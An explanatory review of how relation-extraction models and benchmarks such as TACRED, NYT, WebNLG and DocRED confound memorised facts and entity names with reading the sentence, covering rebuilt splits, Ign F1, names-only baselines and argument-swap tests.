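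The calculation is approximate for two reasons. First, the group scores leave out sentences that mix different kinds of triples (147 in the original NYT test set and 459 in the rearranged one). Second, F1 equals 2C / (P + G), where C is the number of correct triples, P the number the system outputs and G the number in the test set. An exact average would therefore weight each group by P + G, but the calculation above uses only G. If a system outputs few triples for sentences with new facts, the exact average would give those sentences less weight than the calculation does.

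TPLinker's scores on the rearranged NYT confirm that the mix of seen, partly seen and unseen triples matters most to its overall score. It scores 66.7 on partly seen triples and 46.8 on unseen ones, close to its scores on the original split, where these triples were too rare to lower its overall score much. Its score on seen triples falls from 96.0 to 83.3, but they now make up only a seventh of the test set.

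The rearranged split measures this weakness more precisely because it has more sentences with only unseen triples, 886 instead of 88 in NYT and 174 instead of 17 in WebNLG. If we treat the scores as success rates, the standard error for this group falls from about 5 points to under 2 on NYT, and from about 12 points to 4 on WebNLG.

The mix of seen and unseen triples explains less of the drop on WebNLG. Reweighting TPLinker's group scores gives 74.9, which accounts for 14 of the 20 points it lost. The remaining six points may be partly noise, because the prediction depends on the original scores for partly seen and unseen triples, which come from 42 and 17 sentences respectively.

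Lee and colleagues chose rare facts on purpose, so the score of 64.7 doesn't estimate how TPLinker would do on ordinary newspaper text either. A different selection rule would change the proportions and the overall score. For someone who wants to add new facts to a knowledge graph, the scores on the separate groups are more useful.

### Removing facts from the training set

Rearranging changes the test sentences, so the new ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Lee and colleagues also tried a method they call sifting, in which they kept the test sentences, picked 5%, 10% or 15% of the distinct test triples, and deleted every training sentence that contained one of them. The table gives TPLinker's F1 after each deletion.

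| Test triples picked | NYT training sentences | Seen share | F1 | WebNLG training sentences | Seen share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56,196 | 89.6% | 92.4 | 5,019 | 91.1% | 89.0 |
| 5% | 50,599 | 63.2% | 87.0 | 4,776 | 78.0% | 87.0 |
| 10% | 47,152 | 55.5% | 85.6 | 3,951 | 56.5% | 78.9 |
| 15% | 44,003 | 49.3% | 83.5 | 3,193 | 39.2% | 71.1 |

Picking 5% of the triples at random should move about 5% of the test occurrences out of the seen category, but on NYT the seen share fell by 26 points. The draw must have included some very common facts, or the deleted sentences held the only training copies of many other facts. Lee and colleagues made only one draw at each level, so another draw could give a different drop.

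These results help show whether seen triples score higher because the model remembers them or because they are easier, which scores on an ordinary split leave open. At the 15% level, 40% of the NYT test triples were no longer seen in training, and the score had fallen by 8.9 points. Dividing the drop by the share of triples moved gives a loss of about 22 points. If the moved triples had become as hard as those that were new from the start, this figure would have been about 32. By this estimate, roughly two thirds of the gap on NYT comes from having the fact in the training data, and the rest from repeated facts being easier. The same calculation for WebNLG gives a loss of 34 points, against an expected 33, so the training data would explain the whole gap there.

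The estimate is rough. Lee and colleagues chose the best version of each sifted model by its score on the test set, which inflates the sifted scores and makes the loss look smaller. Deleting sentences also shrinks the training set, by 22% on NYT and 36% on WebNLG, which probably makes the loss look larger. However, the smaller training sets did not lower scores on triples that stayed seen. TPLinker's rose from 96.0 to 98.3 on NYT and from 92.6 to 96.7 on WebNLG.

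Sifting deletes whole sentences, so it removes their wording and names as well as their facts. It is good evidence that overlap with the training data raises the score, but it doesn't show that memorized triples are the only reason. Lee and colleagues' third approach leaves the training data unchanged and replaces the names in the test sentences.

### Newer systems on the rearranged data

Luo and colleagues, whose 2026 system scores best on unseen triples in their comparison, report lower shares of seen triples than Lee and colleagues do, at 77.07% in the original NYT test set and 85.23% in WebNLG. Their NYT figures add up to 3,467 triples, but the test set has 5,000 sentences with at least one triple each, so they must be counting each distinct triple once, which explains the lower shares.

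Their own tally of triples per sentence implies at least 7,974 occurrences. If Lee and colleagues' percentages refer to occurrences, about 7,145 of these are seen, and they cover only 2,672 distinct triples, an average of 2.7 occurrences each. The unseen triples hardly repeat, with about 140 occurrences of 132 distinct triples. The seen share is higher when counted by occurrence because common facts occur more often in the test set and are also more likely to be in the training set. F1 on these benchmarks counts every occurrence, so 89.61% is the right figure for judging a score, while 77.07% is better for estimating how many of the facts in the test set are new.

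Recent systems score almost the same on the original benchmarks. On NYT, BiRTE, OneRel, RTF, SOIRP and Luo and colleagues' system all score between 92.8 and 93.6. On the rearranged NYT, the same five range from 63.9 to 68.6, and the 2026 system scores highest.

Luo and colleagues report that their system scores 58.7 on unseen triples in the rearranged WebNLG, a gain of 20.5 points over SOIRP, which scores 38.2. The best earlier result is SPN's 44.4, so the gain over it is 14.3 points. On the rearranged NYT, the gain over the best earlier result is 3.1 points.

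Even the lead on NYT depends on the version of one component. Luo and colleagues tried four versions, and three of them scored between 64.3 and 65.1 on the rearranged NYT, below SOIRP's 67.5. The fourth scored 68.6, and the same score appears in the table of main results. The comparison of versions therefore seems to use the test set, and choosing the best version on it would inflate the reported score.

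### Ignoring shared facts when scoring

DocRED's Ign F1, which leaves out facts shared with the training set, is a cheaper remedy because it changes only the scoring. Hugging Face's *docred / docred.py*, a script for the metric, shows what the exclusion does. A correct extraction counts as shared if the training set has a triple with the same relation and any of the names that the document uses for the two entities. The script then subtracts the shared correct extractions from both parts of the precision:

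Ign precision = (correct − shared correct) / (all extracted − shared correct)

Ign F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and the ordinary recall. Published scores follow this formula. For example, Wizwand's leaderboard *Document-level Relation Extraction on Re-DocRED Full Dataset 1.0 (test)* lists a 2026 model with an ignored precision of 68.94 and a recall of 72.67, and their harmonic mean matches the listed Ign F1 of 70.75 up to rounding.

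Suppose a test set has 100 facts, 40 of which are also in the training set. Two systems each extract 80 triples and get 50 right, so they have the same precision and recall. But system A finds half of the shared facts and half of the new ones, while system B finds nearly all the shared facts and few of the new ones.

| | Shared facts found (of 40) | New facts found (of 60) | F1 | Ign F1 | Recall on new facts |
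|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 30 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 50% |
| System B | 36 | 14 | 55.6 | 38.9 | 23% |

Unlike ordinary F1, Ign F1 separates the two systems. But system A loses 5.6 points even though it has no advantage on shared facts, because the metric removes correct extractions and keeps all the wrong ones. System B still looks better than it should, because its recall of 50% includes the shared facts. The gap between F1 and Ign F1 therefore does not directly measure memorisation.

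In *DocRED*'s own experiments, a BiLSTM, a type of network older than BERT, scored an F1 of 51.06 and an Ign F1 of 48.78 after training on 3,053 human-annotated documents. After training on 101,873 documents with automatic labels, it scored 49.80 and 39.15. The automatic training set contains 881,298 distinct facts and the human one 34,715, so the automatic set overlaps much more with the test set. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the correct extractions after training on automatic labels would be facts shared with the training set, against about one in six after training on human labels. Judged by F1 alone, automatic labels would look nearly as good as human ones.

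*DOREMI* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) improves extraction of rare relations by having people annotate a small number of well-chosen examples. For relations with fewer than 100 training examples in Re-DocRED, the paper reports an improvement over an earlier method of 1.3% in F1 but 33.5% in Ign F1.

### Keeping names or documents on one side of the split

Ign F1 and the rearranged data deal with whole triples, while *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* (Babl, Hennen and colleagues, 2025) examines single names in named-entity recognition. It reports that 99% of the NYT test sentences contain a name from the training set, compared with 83% in CoNLL04 and 70% in ACE05. On NYT, the three models tested found 94% to 96% of all names, but only 69% to 82% of names absent from training.

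To make cleaner splits, they treat a dataset as a network in which each document is a node and each link is weighted by the number of names the two documents share. A minimum-cut algorithm then divides the network into training, development and test sets of the required sizes, keeping the total weight of the links between sets as small as possible. Documents that share many names therefore tend to end up in the same set.

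The method removed all names shared between splits from ACE05, SciERC and two biomedical datasets, but not from NYT. Removing them all is possible only if the documents fall into groups with no names in common. News articles probably don't, because names such as New York and Iraq appear in so many of them. Separating names can also leave too few examples of some entity types. On ACE05 and one of the biomedical datasets, Babl and colleagues had to change the proportions of the training, validation and test sets to get at least 20 examples of each type.

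They leave relation extraction to future work and expect it to be resource-intensive and complex. Linking sentences that share a triple would give a sparser network than linking those that share names, and might make NYT easier to split. This method could put all the sentences about a common fact in the test set, so it wouldn't have to favour rare facts as Lee and colleagues' rule does.

Training and test data can share whole sentences as well as names and triples. In AIMed, a dataset of protein interactions, a sentence that mentions three proteins gives three pairs, and each pair becomes a separate example with almost the same text. A random split can therefore put the same sentence in both training and test data. *Memorization vs. Generalization* compares random splits of AIMed with splits that keep all examples from a document together.

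BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, scored 77.9 with random splits and 64.4 with splits by document. Two older networks lost 13 and 14 points. All the models saw placeholders instead of protein names, so the losses must come from the surrounding text, not from memorised names. Splitting by document reduced the average overlap in three-word sequences between a test example and its closest training example from 73% to 21%.

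A lower score on a rebuilt split is therefore not enough to show that a model relied on names. Lee and colleagues' rearrangement moves sentences according to their triples, so two similarly worded sentences from the same article can still end up on opposite sides of the split.

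## Models given only the names or only the sentence

Rebuilding a split changes which facts are in the training data, but the model still gets both the names and the sentence at test time. To find out what each contributes, researchers remove one. Some train a new model on the reduced input. Training on the two names alone, for example, measures how well names predict the labels in a dataset. Others take a model trained on complete input and blank out the sentence at test time, which measures how that model responds to a kind of input it was not trained on.

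### Training a model on part of the input

Han and colleagues compared three inputs: the normal sentence, the sentence with each name replaced by a placeholder (context only), and the two names alone (names only). On TACRED, BERT's F1 was 66.6 with the normal sentence, 55.4 with context only and 41.2 with names only. Wiki80 has 80 relations and, according to OpenNRE's *Settings and Benchmark*, derives from the Wikipedia dataset FewRel. There, BERT's accuracy was 86.1% with the normal sentence, and it was higher with names only (76.3%) than with context only (73.4%). Han and colleagues concluded that models learn more from names than from the text, contrary to human intuition.

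The Wiki80 result did not hold when Peng and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with a BERT model that scored higher overall. Context alone gave 81.0%, only slightly more than the 78.1% from names alone.

Peng and colleagues also ran a fuller experiment on TACRED, training models separately on each of five input formats. CNN is a convolutional network much smaller than BERT, and MTB is BERT with additional pretraining from *Matching the Blanks*. The table gives F1 scores.

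| Input | Example | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and context | Bill was born in Seattle | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Types and context | PERSON was born in CITY | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was born in OBJECT | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Names only | Bill, Seattle | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Types only | PERSON, CITY | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

A score of 46.6 is high for a model that never receives a sentence, since always answering no_relation would score zero here. Context is still more useful than the names, as BERT loses 22 points without the context and 11 without the names.

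A model given only the names does much better on some datasets than on others. These are BERT's scores after training on all the data (accuracy for Wiki80, micro F1 for the others).

| | Names and context | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| SemEval | 87.1 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| Wiki80 | 91.3 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| ChemProt | 79.2 | 77.7 | 46.3 |

Wiki80 has no no_relation label, so the model only has to choose among 80 relations, and the two entity names often narrow the choice to a few. In TACRED the main difficulty is deciding whether the sentence expresses any relation at all, and a model can't do this from the names alone.

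The Wiki80 scores also show that the two sources overlap. One model is right on 78.1% of the sentences and the other on 81.0%, so both must be right on at least 59.1%. When the full model gets one of those sentences right, we can't tell from its answer whether it used the names, the context or both.

ChemProt covers relations between chemicals and proteins, so the entity types are nearly always the same and can't help a model choose a relation. Names also help little. With 1% of the training data, about 42 sentences, BERT scored 36.2 on every input format, probably because it had only learned to give the most common answer. Training on names alone with all the data gave a score ten points higher. In a separate test with only a few examples per relation, names-only accuracy also fell much further than context-only accuracy when Peng and colleagues moved from Wikipedia to biomedical text.

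A low names-only score doesn't prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes this point about natural language inference. In one example, the hypothesis that a boy is crying occurs with both entailment and contradiction, so a model that sees only hypotheses can't label it. But in the training examples labeled contradiction, the premise mentions a camera, and a model that sees both sentences can use that word as a shortcut. Similarly, a protein name in ChemProt might predict a relation only when an irrelevant word appears nearby, and a names-only model would miss this.

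### Small training sets

Names are most useful when training data is scarce. With 1% of TACRED's training set, BERT scored 22.0 given only the names, 21.1 given the full input and 16.7 given only the context. If that sample of about 680 examples resembles the whole set, only about 130 contain a relation, or about three for each of the 41 relations. The difference between 22.0 and 21.1 is therefore almost certainly noise, but adding the sentence to the names did not measurably help the model.

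With 10% of the training data, the scores were 57.9 for full input, 44.6 for context only and 43.3 for names only. Using all the data raised the context-only score by 12.4 points and the names-only score by only 3.3. BERT seems to learn most of what it can from the names within a few thousand examples, but it keeps learning from the context as the data grows.

This pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On SemEval, the context-only model beat the names-only model even with 1% of the training data (29.4 against 24.5). On Wiki80, names were ahead at 1% (46.3 against 41.3), but the context-only scores there are unreliable. Peng and colleagues' table gives the same context-only score at 1% and 10% for each of three models, so one of the two columns was probably copied by mistake. Pretraining matters too, since the full-input model scored well above the names-only model with 1% of TACRED (48.5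 against 35.0) when it started from Peng and colleagues' own pretraining method.

### What the context-only model gets wrong

Hiding the names lowers BERT's score on TACRED by 11 points. To see why, Peng and colleagues sampled 10% of the test examples that the full-input model got right and the context-only model got wrong. They removed the mislabeled examples and sorted the rest by hand.

- In 42%, the sentence has a clear pattern that the context-only model missed. One such sentence reports that MetLife will acquire an AIG unit, the American Life Insurance company (ALICO). The right label is subsidiaries, and the model answered no_relation.
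- In 31%, even a person could not tell the relation with the names hidden. One sentence mentions "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby", and without the word "Baptist" nothing in it points to religion.
- In 27%, hiding the names makes the sentence ambiguous, for example between a country and a state.

Peng and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that the full-input model may get such sentences right through shallow cues in the names. That is possible, but context-only input hides the entities' types as well as their identities. A model that doesn't know both arguments are organisations has a harder time recognising a subsidiary relation, however clear the wording is to a person. Replacing the names with types recovers almost all of the lost points, so the full-input model could be getting many of these sentences right from type cues, without having memorised any names.

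Context-only scores also depend on how researchers hide the names. Zhou and Chen's type placeholders worked well with BERT-large on TACRED, but RoBERTa-large, otherwise the stronger model, reached an F1 of only 60.9 with them. The placeholders are new tokens that were not in the language model's pretraining data, and RoBERTa handles them badly. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) reports 22.0 for Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa classifier with both names and types hidden, while Peng and colleagues' BERT scored 57.0. So a context-only score is best treated as a lower limit on how much the sentences reveal about the relation.

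### How much of a name is its type

Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in names is type information. Their main evidence is that BERT did as well with types (68.6) as with names (68.3). With types, BERT also got 95.7% of the examples right that it had got right with names.

Types help more alongside a sentence than on their own, so the types-only score of 27.7, 19 points below the names-only score, does not contradict the point above. TACRED has two subject types and 16 object types, so a types-only model can receive at most 32 different inputs, and it always gives the same answer to the same input. Because 81% of the training examples are labeled no_relation, the model will predict that label for most of the 32. Once a sentence shows that some relation holds, the model can use the type to choose between, say, city of birth and country of birth. Adding types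 to the context raised BERT's score from 57.0 to 68.6.

The 95.7% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most correct answers on TACRED are no_relation. BERT probably gets about 13,800 of the 15,509 test examples right, and about 2,300 of those are actual relations. The remaining 4.3% would be about 600 of the 13,800. If they were all relations, the names would matter for about a quarter of the relations BERT extracts correctly.

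The versions with names and with types may also have tied because two differences between them cancel out. The version with types gets TACRED's type label, which the version with names has to infer, but it loses all other information in the name. Zhou and Chen's comparison of markers and placeholders measures the two effects separately. With BERT-base, adding types to names gained 3.1 points, and adding names to types gained 1.9 points.

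Names help even on test examples whose names never occur in the training data. On that part of Re-TACRED, adding names to entity types raised BERT-base's score by 3.2 points and BERT-large's by 4.2. This is probably partly because names can indicate finer types than TACRED's labels, which use "organization" for banks, churches and universities. Names also help a model interpret the sentence. When placeholders replaced the two mentions, BERT labelled "Natalie Hagemo" and "she" as parent and child in a sentence about Hagemo giving birth, although both refer to Hagemo.

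Results on SemEval give a rough idea of how much of a names-only model's score comes from repeated words. In *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018) reduced every sentence to the form "subject and object" and trained an older type of network on the result. It scored 65.1 when it started from GloVe vectors, which are computed from a large text collection so that similar words get similar vectors, and 47.9 without them. The 17-point difference comes from knowing that an unfamiliar word resembles a familiar one, which is close to knowing its type. The 47.9 comes from words that appear in both training and test sentences, but even that isn't purely memory of particular things, since "box" names a kind of container wherever it occurs.

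Types can matter even more in specialised text. In *TIJERE* (2026), a system that extracts relations from cyberattack reports, adding entity types gave much of the gain from all the expert features combined. The relation between a hacker group and a piece of software is nearly always "uses". Names such as "APT29" and "Mimikatz" helped less, because a model needs knowledge of cybersecurity to interpret them.

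On TACRED, Peng and colleagues are about right that names mostly add type information to a sentence, but a model given the names may still use more than their types.

### Why names predict so much in TACRED

TACRED's subjects come from an evaluation that, according to Zhang and colleagues, used 100 people and organisations as queries each year. Crowd workers labelled sentences that mention one of them. The dataset therefore has few subjects and many sentences about each. Wang and colleagues count only 420 different subject names in the 15,509 test examples, an average of 37 per name. The company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 examples.

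This reuse doesn't by itself let a model memorise the answers, because the training and test queries come from different years. It mainly makes the test set less varied than its size suggests. If a model has learned something false about ShopperTrak, that single error can affect 270 examples.

The training set has the same structure. Its 68,124 examples come from at most 400 queries from four years, an average of at least 170 examples per query. A model can learn a lot about those people and organisations, but little of it applies to the subjects in the test set.

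Zhou and Chen's filter for new names removed 10,910 test examples, so 70% of the test set contains at least one name from the training set. These shared names are probably mostly pronouns and objects such as countries, job titles and religions. An object like "chief executive" or "Islam" greatly narrows the possible relations, whoever the subject is.

Annotation errors may raise names-only scores further. Adding types to the markers improves scores much less on Re-TACRED than on TACRED. The gain also shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.5 points on the TACRED test examples whose labels Re-TACRED left unchanged. Zhou and Chen suspect that some annotators chose a relation from the two names without reading the whole sentence. A names-only model would tend to agree with those annotators, so part of its score of 46.6 may come from matching wrong labels.

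### Blanking the sentence for a trained model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, took Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa classifier, trained on complete sentences, and hid every word of the test sentences except the two names. Among examples the classifier had originally labelled title, employee_of or origin, its first choice stayed the same in more than half of cases, and the original label was among its top two choices in more than 80%.

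The paper also gives examples where the names seem to have caused the model's errors. In one sentence, a woman called Bibi refuses her fellow farmhands' demands that she convert to Islam. The model labelled Bibi and Islam with the religion relation, both with the sentence and with it blanked. It also extracted the United States as ShopperTrak's headquarters from a sentence about a blizzard and foot traffic in American shops.

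The experiment can't show that the model ignored the sentence in half of the cases. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of a person and a job title, and the sentences state the title relation for 60 of them. One model uses the sentences and labels all 100 pairs correctly. A second model ignores the sentences and always predicts title. With the sentences blanked, both will probably predict title for every pair, because it is the more likely label for a person and a job title. Wang and colleagues' measure covers only the pairs for which a model predicted title when given the sentence, so both models get 100%. The 40 pairs whose sentences don't state the relation would distinguish the models, because the first switches from no_relation to title when the sentence is removed, while the second predicts title both times.

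The top-two figure is even less informative. For a person and a job title, only the labels title and no_relation fit the types, so any model that follows the type constraints will have title among its top two predictions.

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that names are shortcuts to the correct label in more than 70% of the instances in TACRED and its corrected versions. They blanked the sentences given to LUKE, a language model pretrained on knowledge graphs as well as text, and counted a shortcut whenever its answer from the names alone matched the correct label.

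If the 70% covers all labels, including no_relation, it is no evidence that names reveal the relation. A program that always answers no_relation matches the label in 78.6% of the test examples without looking at the names. No_relation is also the sensible answer to a blank sentence, which states nothing.

The figure would mean much more if it covered only the 3,325 examples that state a relation, because blanked LUKE would then recover over 70% of the relations from names alone. That is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' names-only F1 of 46.6. At 70% recall, an F1 that low implies a precision of about 35%, or nearly two wrong relations for every right one. LUKE might be that imprecise, since it never trained on blank sentences, but then its predictions from names would be unreliable. The 2023 analysis's breakdown by relation is more useful than the overall figure, because no_relation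 can't inflate the share for title or employee_of.

### Whether the full model takes the shortcut

A high names-only score shows that relations in a dataset can often be predicted from entity names, but not that a model trained on whole sentences predicts them that way. Researchers have studied this second question most closely in natural language inference, where classifiers that see only the hypothesis beat chance on many datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that such a classifier is a different model from one trained on both sentences, so its score is evidence about the data. They also object to blanking part of a trained model's input, because if the answer stays the same, the model may be relying on the part that remains or may just be behaving oddly on unusual input.

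Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the part that model had not seen so that the right label changed. The full-input model could still use the edited context to move away from the label that the shortcut suggested. Elazar and colleagues tried a version that took less work on ten datasets for several tasks, replacing one part of each input with the same part of a random other example. Their results were more mixed, since models did not always rely on the shortcuts in their training data, and how much they did depended on the dataset.

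Wang and colleagues (2022) built a test set of only those examples where the answer predicted from the names alone is wrong. A model that always gave that answer would score zero on it. LUKE got a macro F1 of 51.9 on this part of TACRED, against 58.8 on the whole test set, and 65.3 against 80.2 on Re-TACRED, so it must often have used the sentence to overrule the names. The drops are consistent with some reliance on names, but they are hard to interpret because filtering also changes the mix of labels and removes many easy examples.

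Errors by models given the full input suggest that answering from types alone is a minor problem on TACRED. Alt and colleagues had linguists classify 1,017 test examples on which the most common answer of their 49 models was wrong. In 52 examples, about 5%, the models seemed to ignore the context and answer from the types. One sentence describes Bibi as a mother of five, and the models took "five" for her age. In 646 examples, the models answered no_relation although the sentence states a relation. Names could cause some of those errors too, as in the Bank of America example, but most can't come from guessing a relation that fits the names.

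Alt and colleagues also deleted words from the test sentences and compared two trained models. KnowBERT receives the names along with information about entities from knowledge bases, while SpanBERT receives type placeholders instead of names. On examples where the two arguments have the same type and a relation holds, such as two people who are siblings, both scored about 89. Deleting everything except the arguments and the words between them lowered SpanBERT's score to 58.2 but KnowBERT's only to 83.8. The names, or the knowledge-base information, seem to make up for most of the missing words.

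When Alt and colleagues deleted the words between the arguments, KnowBERT fell to 49.0 and SpanBERT to 47.7. If KnowBERT were answering mainly from the names, it should have lost much less than SpanBERT. Entity types don't help with these pairs of people, who can be spouses, siblings or parent and child. For pairs of a person and a place, KnowBERT had a larger advantage, losing 13.6 points while SpanBERT lost 18.8.

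The clearest sign that names displace context comes from Zhang, Qi and Manning's experiments on SemEval. Their network, trained on normal sentences, scored 83.6 on the development set, but 62.4 when they replaced the arguments in that set with a token for unknown words. A version trained with the arguments hidden from the start scored 74.7. The sentences without their arguments therefore contain enough information to score at least 74.7, but the network trained with the names used much less of it.

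The 12-point gap may not be due entirely to reliance on names, because an unknown-word token in both argument positions was an unusual input for the normally trained network. Filling those positions with real but unfamiliar words would avoid that problem.

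## Swapped arguments and sentences with several possible pairs

A model can use the whole sentence and still attach the relation to the wrong people. Two tests check for this with complete sentences where the answer depends on who plays which role. Taillé and colleagues swapped the two names in a sentence, so that a fact from the training set became false. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, collected sentences with several pairs of names that the relation might connect.

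### Swapping killer and victim

The CoNLL04 test sentence "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" contains the triple (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), which also appears in the training set. Taillé and colleagues swapped the two names, so that Lincoln assassinates Booth. The correct triple is then (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth), even though it is historically false.

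Swapping the arguments only works for a relation that has a direction and connects two entities of the same type. In CoNLL04, only Kill and Located in qualify. Taillé and colleagues took the test sentences with exactly one triple of the relation and computed two F1 scores on the swapped versions. The first counts the new triple as correct, and the second, called revRE, counts the original triple as correct. A high revRE therefore means the model often extracts a fact the sentence no longer states.

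| | Original sentences | Swapped, new triple | Swapped, old triple (revRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kill** | | | |
| Ent-SpERT | 85.1 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| **Located in** | | | |
| Ent-SpERT | 78.3 | 30.3 | 24.8 |
| SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

After the arguments of the Kill relation are swapped, SpERT and TABTO extract the original triple more often than the new one. SpERT finds the names equally well before and after the swap, so trouble finding them can't explain this.

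The other words are the same in the original and swapped sentences, so a model that relied only on them would do equally well on both. SpERT instead finds 84% of the Kill triples in the original sentences and 37% in the swapped ones. A model that relied only on the names would output the old triple about as often as before the swap, but SpERT outputs it in 61% of the swapped sentences. SpERT therefore seems to use both the names and the other words, and to rely more on the names. Some of the other words also favor the old triple, since "was an actor" still fits Booth.

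PURE's advantage is mainly that it rarely repeats the old triple. It finds the new triple in 44% of the swapped Kill sentences, not much more than SpERT's 37%, but outputs the old one in only 12%. It outputs neither in at least 44% of the swapped sentences, although it found the correct triple in 81% of the original sentences.

Taillé and colleagues don't say how many sentences they swapped, but their recall figures, averaged over five runs, fit 45 sentences for Kill and 37 for Located in. With those counts, the gap between 37% and 44% is about three sentences and could easily be chance, while the gap between 61% and 12% is about 22 sentences, too many to be chance.

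Even PURE sometimes extracts the historical relation instead of the one in the sentence. When a swapped sentence had Kennedy firing a rifle at Oswald's motorcade, all four models predicted that Oswald killed Kennedy. In another swapped sentence, Martin Luther King is suspected of assassinating James Earl Ray. PURE and TABTO extracted only the new triple, in which King kills Ray, while both versions of SpERT also extracted the original, in which Ray kills King.

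### What the swap can and cannot show

Taillé and colleagues suggest that PURE does better because its relation step can use entity types, whereas most end-to-end models use the same word-based representation to find a name and to classify its relations. This is plausible but untested. Types don't distinguish a killer from a victim, since both are people, so they could help only by making the classifier depend less on the names. PURE also trains a separate copy of BERT for relations, which might matter as much. Testing the explanation would require a version of PURE without types.

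SpERT and Ent-SpERT differ only in the summary of the words between the names, which makes no difference on the Kill relation. This is expected because the summary is the same whichever person is the head, so it can indicate that a killing took place but not who did it.

The old triple may also come from pretraining, as Taillé and colleagues acknowledge. BERT's pretraining text includes Wikipedia, so it almost certainly includes accounts of Lincoln's assassination. But PURE starts from the same BERT and rarely outputs the old triple, so pretraining alone doesn't make a model output it.

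A high revRE can also arise without retention of training triples. Taillé and colleagues swapped every eligible sentence, whether or not its original triple was in the training set. A model could output an original triple absent from that set because it had learned from a different training triple that Booth is a killer, or because of leftover clues in the sentence. Separate scores for seen and unseen triples would have helped to distinguish these cases.

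The results for Located in are harder to interpret than those for Kill, and are weaker evidence, because the heads of Located in are mostly cities and its tails mostly countries. One swapped sentence reads "In Indiana, downed tree limbs interrupted power in parts of Indianapolis." All four models answered that Indianapolis is in Indiana. The test counts this as an error, but a careful person would read the sentence the same way.

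### Swapping the markers instead of the names

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (*Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?*, 2021) swapped the markers that identify the first argument (e1) and the second (e2) for a classifier, leaving the sentence unchanged. In "Jack is the father of Jackson", the swap changes the label from Father-Child(e1,e2) to Father-Child(e2,e1). The facts stay the same, so a model can't fail by recalling an outdated fact.

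They tested classifiers on SemEval, whose arguments are common nouns. One BERT-base classifier, which predicts from a single vector for the whole sentence, scored a macro F1 of 81.3 on the original test set and 7.7 after the arguments were swapped. For 79% of the examples it had labeled correctly, it predicted the same label, including the direction, after the swap. A classifier that uses the vectors at the two opening markers, the more common design, fell from 86.5 to 40.4. With BERT-large, it fell from 89.2 to 61.4.

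Lyu and colleagues then added a copy of every training sentence with its markers exchanged. The weakest classifier now scored 87.9 on the original test set and 87.6 on the exchanged one. It was able to learn direction, but the original training data did little to require it.

Prompted language models make similar errors. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, about each entity pair again in reverse order, where the right answer is that no relation holds. On CoNLL04, GPT-3.5 switched to that answer in 28% of cases and GPT-4 in 85%. GPT-4 switched in only 46% on NYT and 49% on SemEval.

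Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, report low scores for five small open models on pairs of relations such as child and father, but a flaw in the test may explain them. In their example, the answer counted as correct for the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels is "child". The description they give the models defines child as running from parent to child, so a model that followed it would be marked wrong.

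### The event and type heuristics

Rosenman and colleagues describe three rules that let a classifier score well on TACRED without checking who is related to whom. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a pair in the sentence "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John and Mary" has the date_of_birth relation.

- The event heuristic says yes if the sentence mentions the relation at all. It accepts Ed and 1561, but also John and 1561, and even Ed and Mary.
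- The type heuristic says yes if the two arguments are the right kinds of things, here a person and a date, whatever the sentence states about them.
- The event-plus-type heuristic requires both. It rejects Ed and Mary, since Mary is not a date, but still accepts John and 1561.

The type heuristic works best when only one relation fits a pair of types. In TACRED, religion is the only relation between a person and a religion. Rosenman and colleagues ran a TACRED-trained classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that name a person and a religion, and it predicted the religion relation in 8,156 of them. In a random sample of 100 of those predictions, 42 were wrong. The same heuristic could explain the error about Bibi and Islam that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can classify "Islam" as a religion even if it has learned nothing about Bibi.

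A model can get most TACRED labels right with the event-plus-type heuristic, which detects whether the sentence mentions a relation that fits the entity types. Only 17.2% of TACRED sentences have more than one labelled pair, and only 3.46% have pairs with different labels. The collection method also favoured pairs that were likely to be related. If a sentence states a birth date, the labelled pair is probably the person born and that date. A no_relation pair probably comes from a sentence that states no relevant relation.

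None of these rules requires memorizing names. Rosenman and colleagues mention classifying from prior knowledge about the two entities, but leave it outside the scope of their work. The two kinds of shortcut can produce opposite errors. Suppose the test sentence is "Anna Berg lives in Turin and Mark Silva lives in Porto," and the training set's only fact about these people and cities is (Anna Berg, born_in, Turin).

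| Pair | Right answer | Name memory alone | Event-plus-type heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, Turin | lives_in | born_in (wrong) | lives_in |
| Mark Silva, Porto | lives_in | no_relation (wrong) | lives_in |
| Anna Berg, Porto | no_relation | no_relation | lives_in (wrong) |
| Mark Silva, Turin | no_relation | no_relation | lives_in (wrong) |

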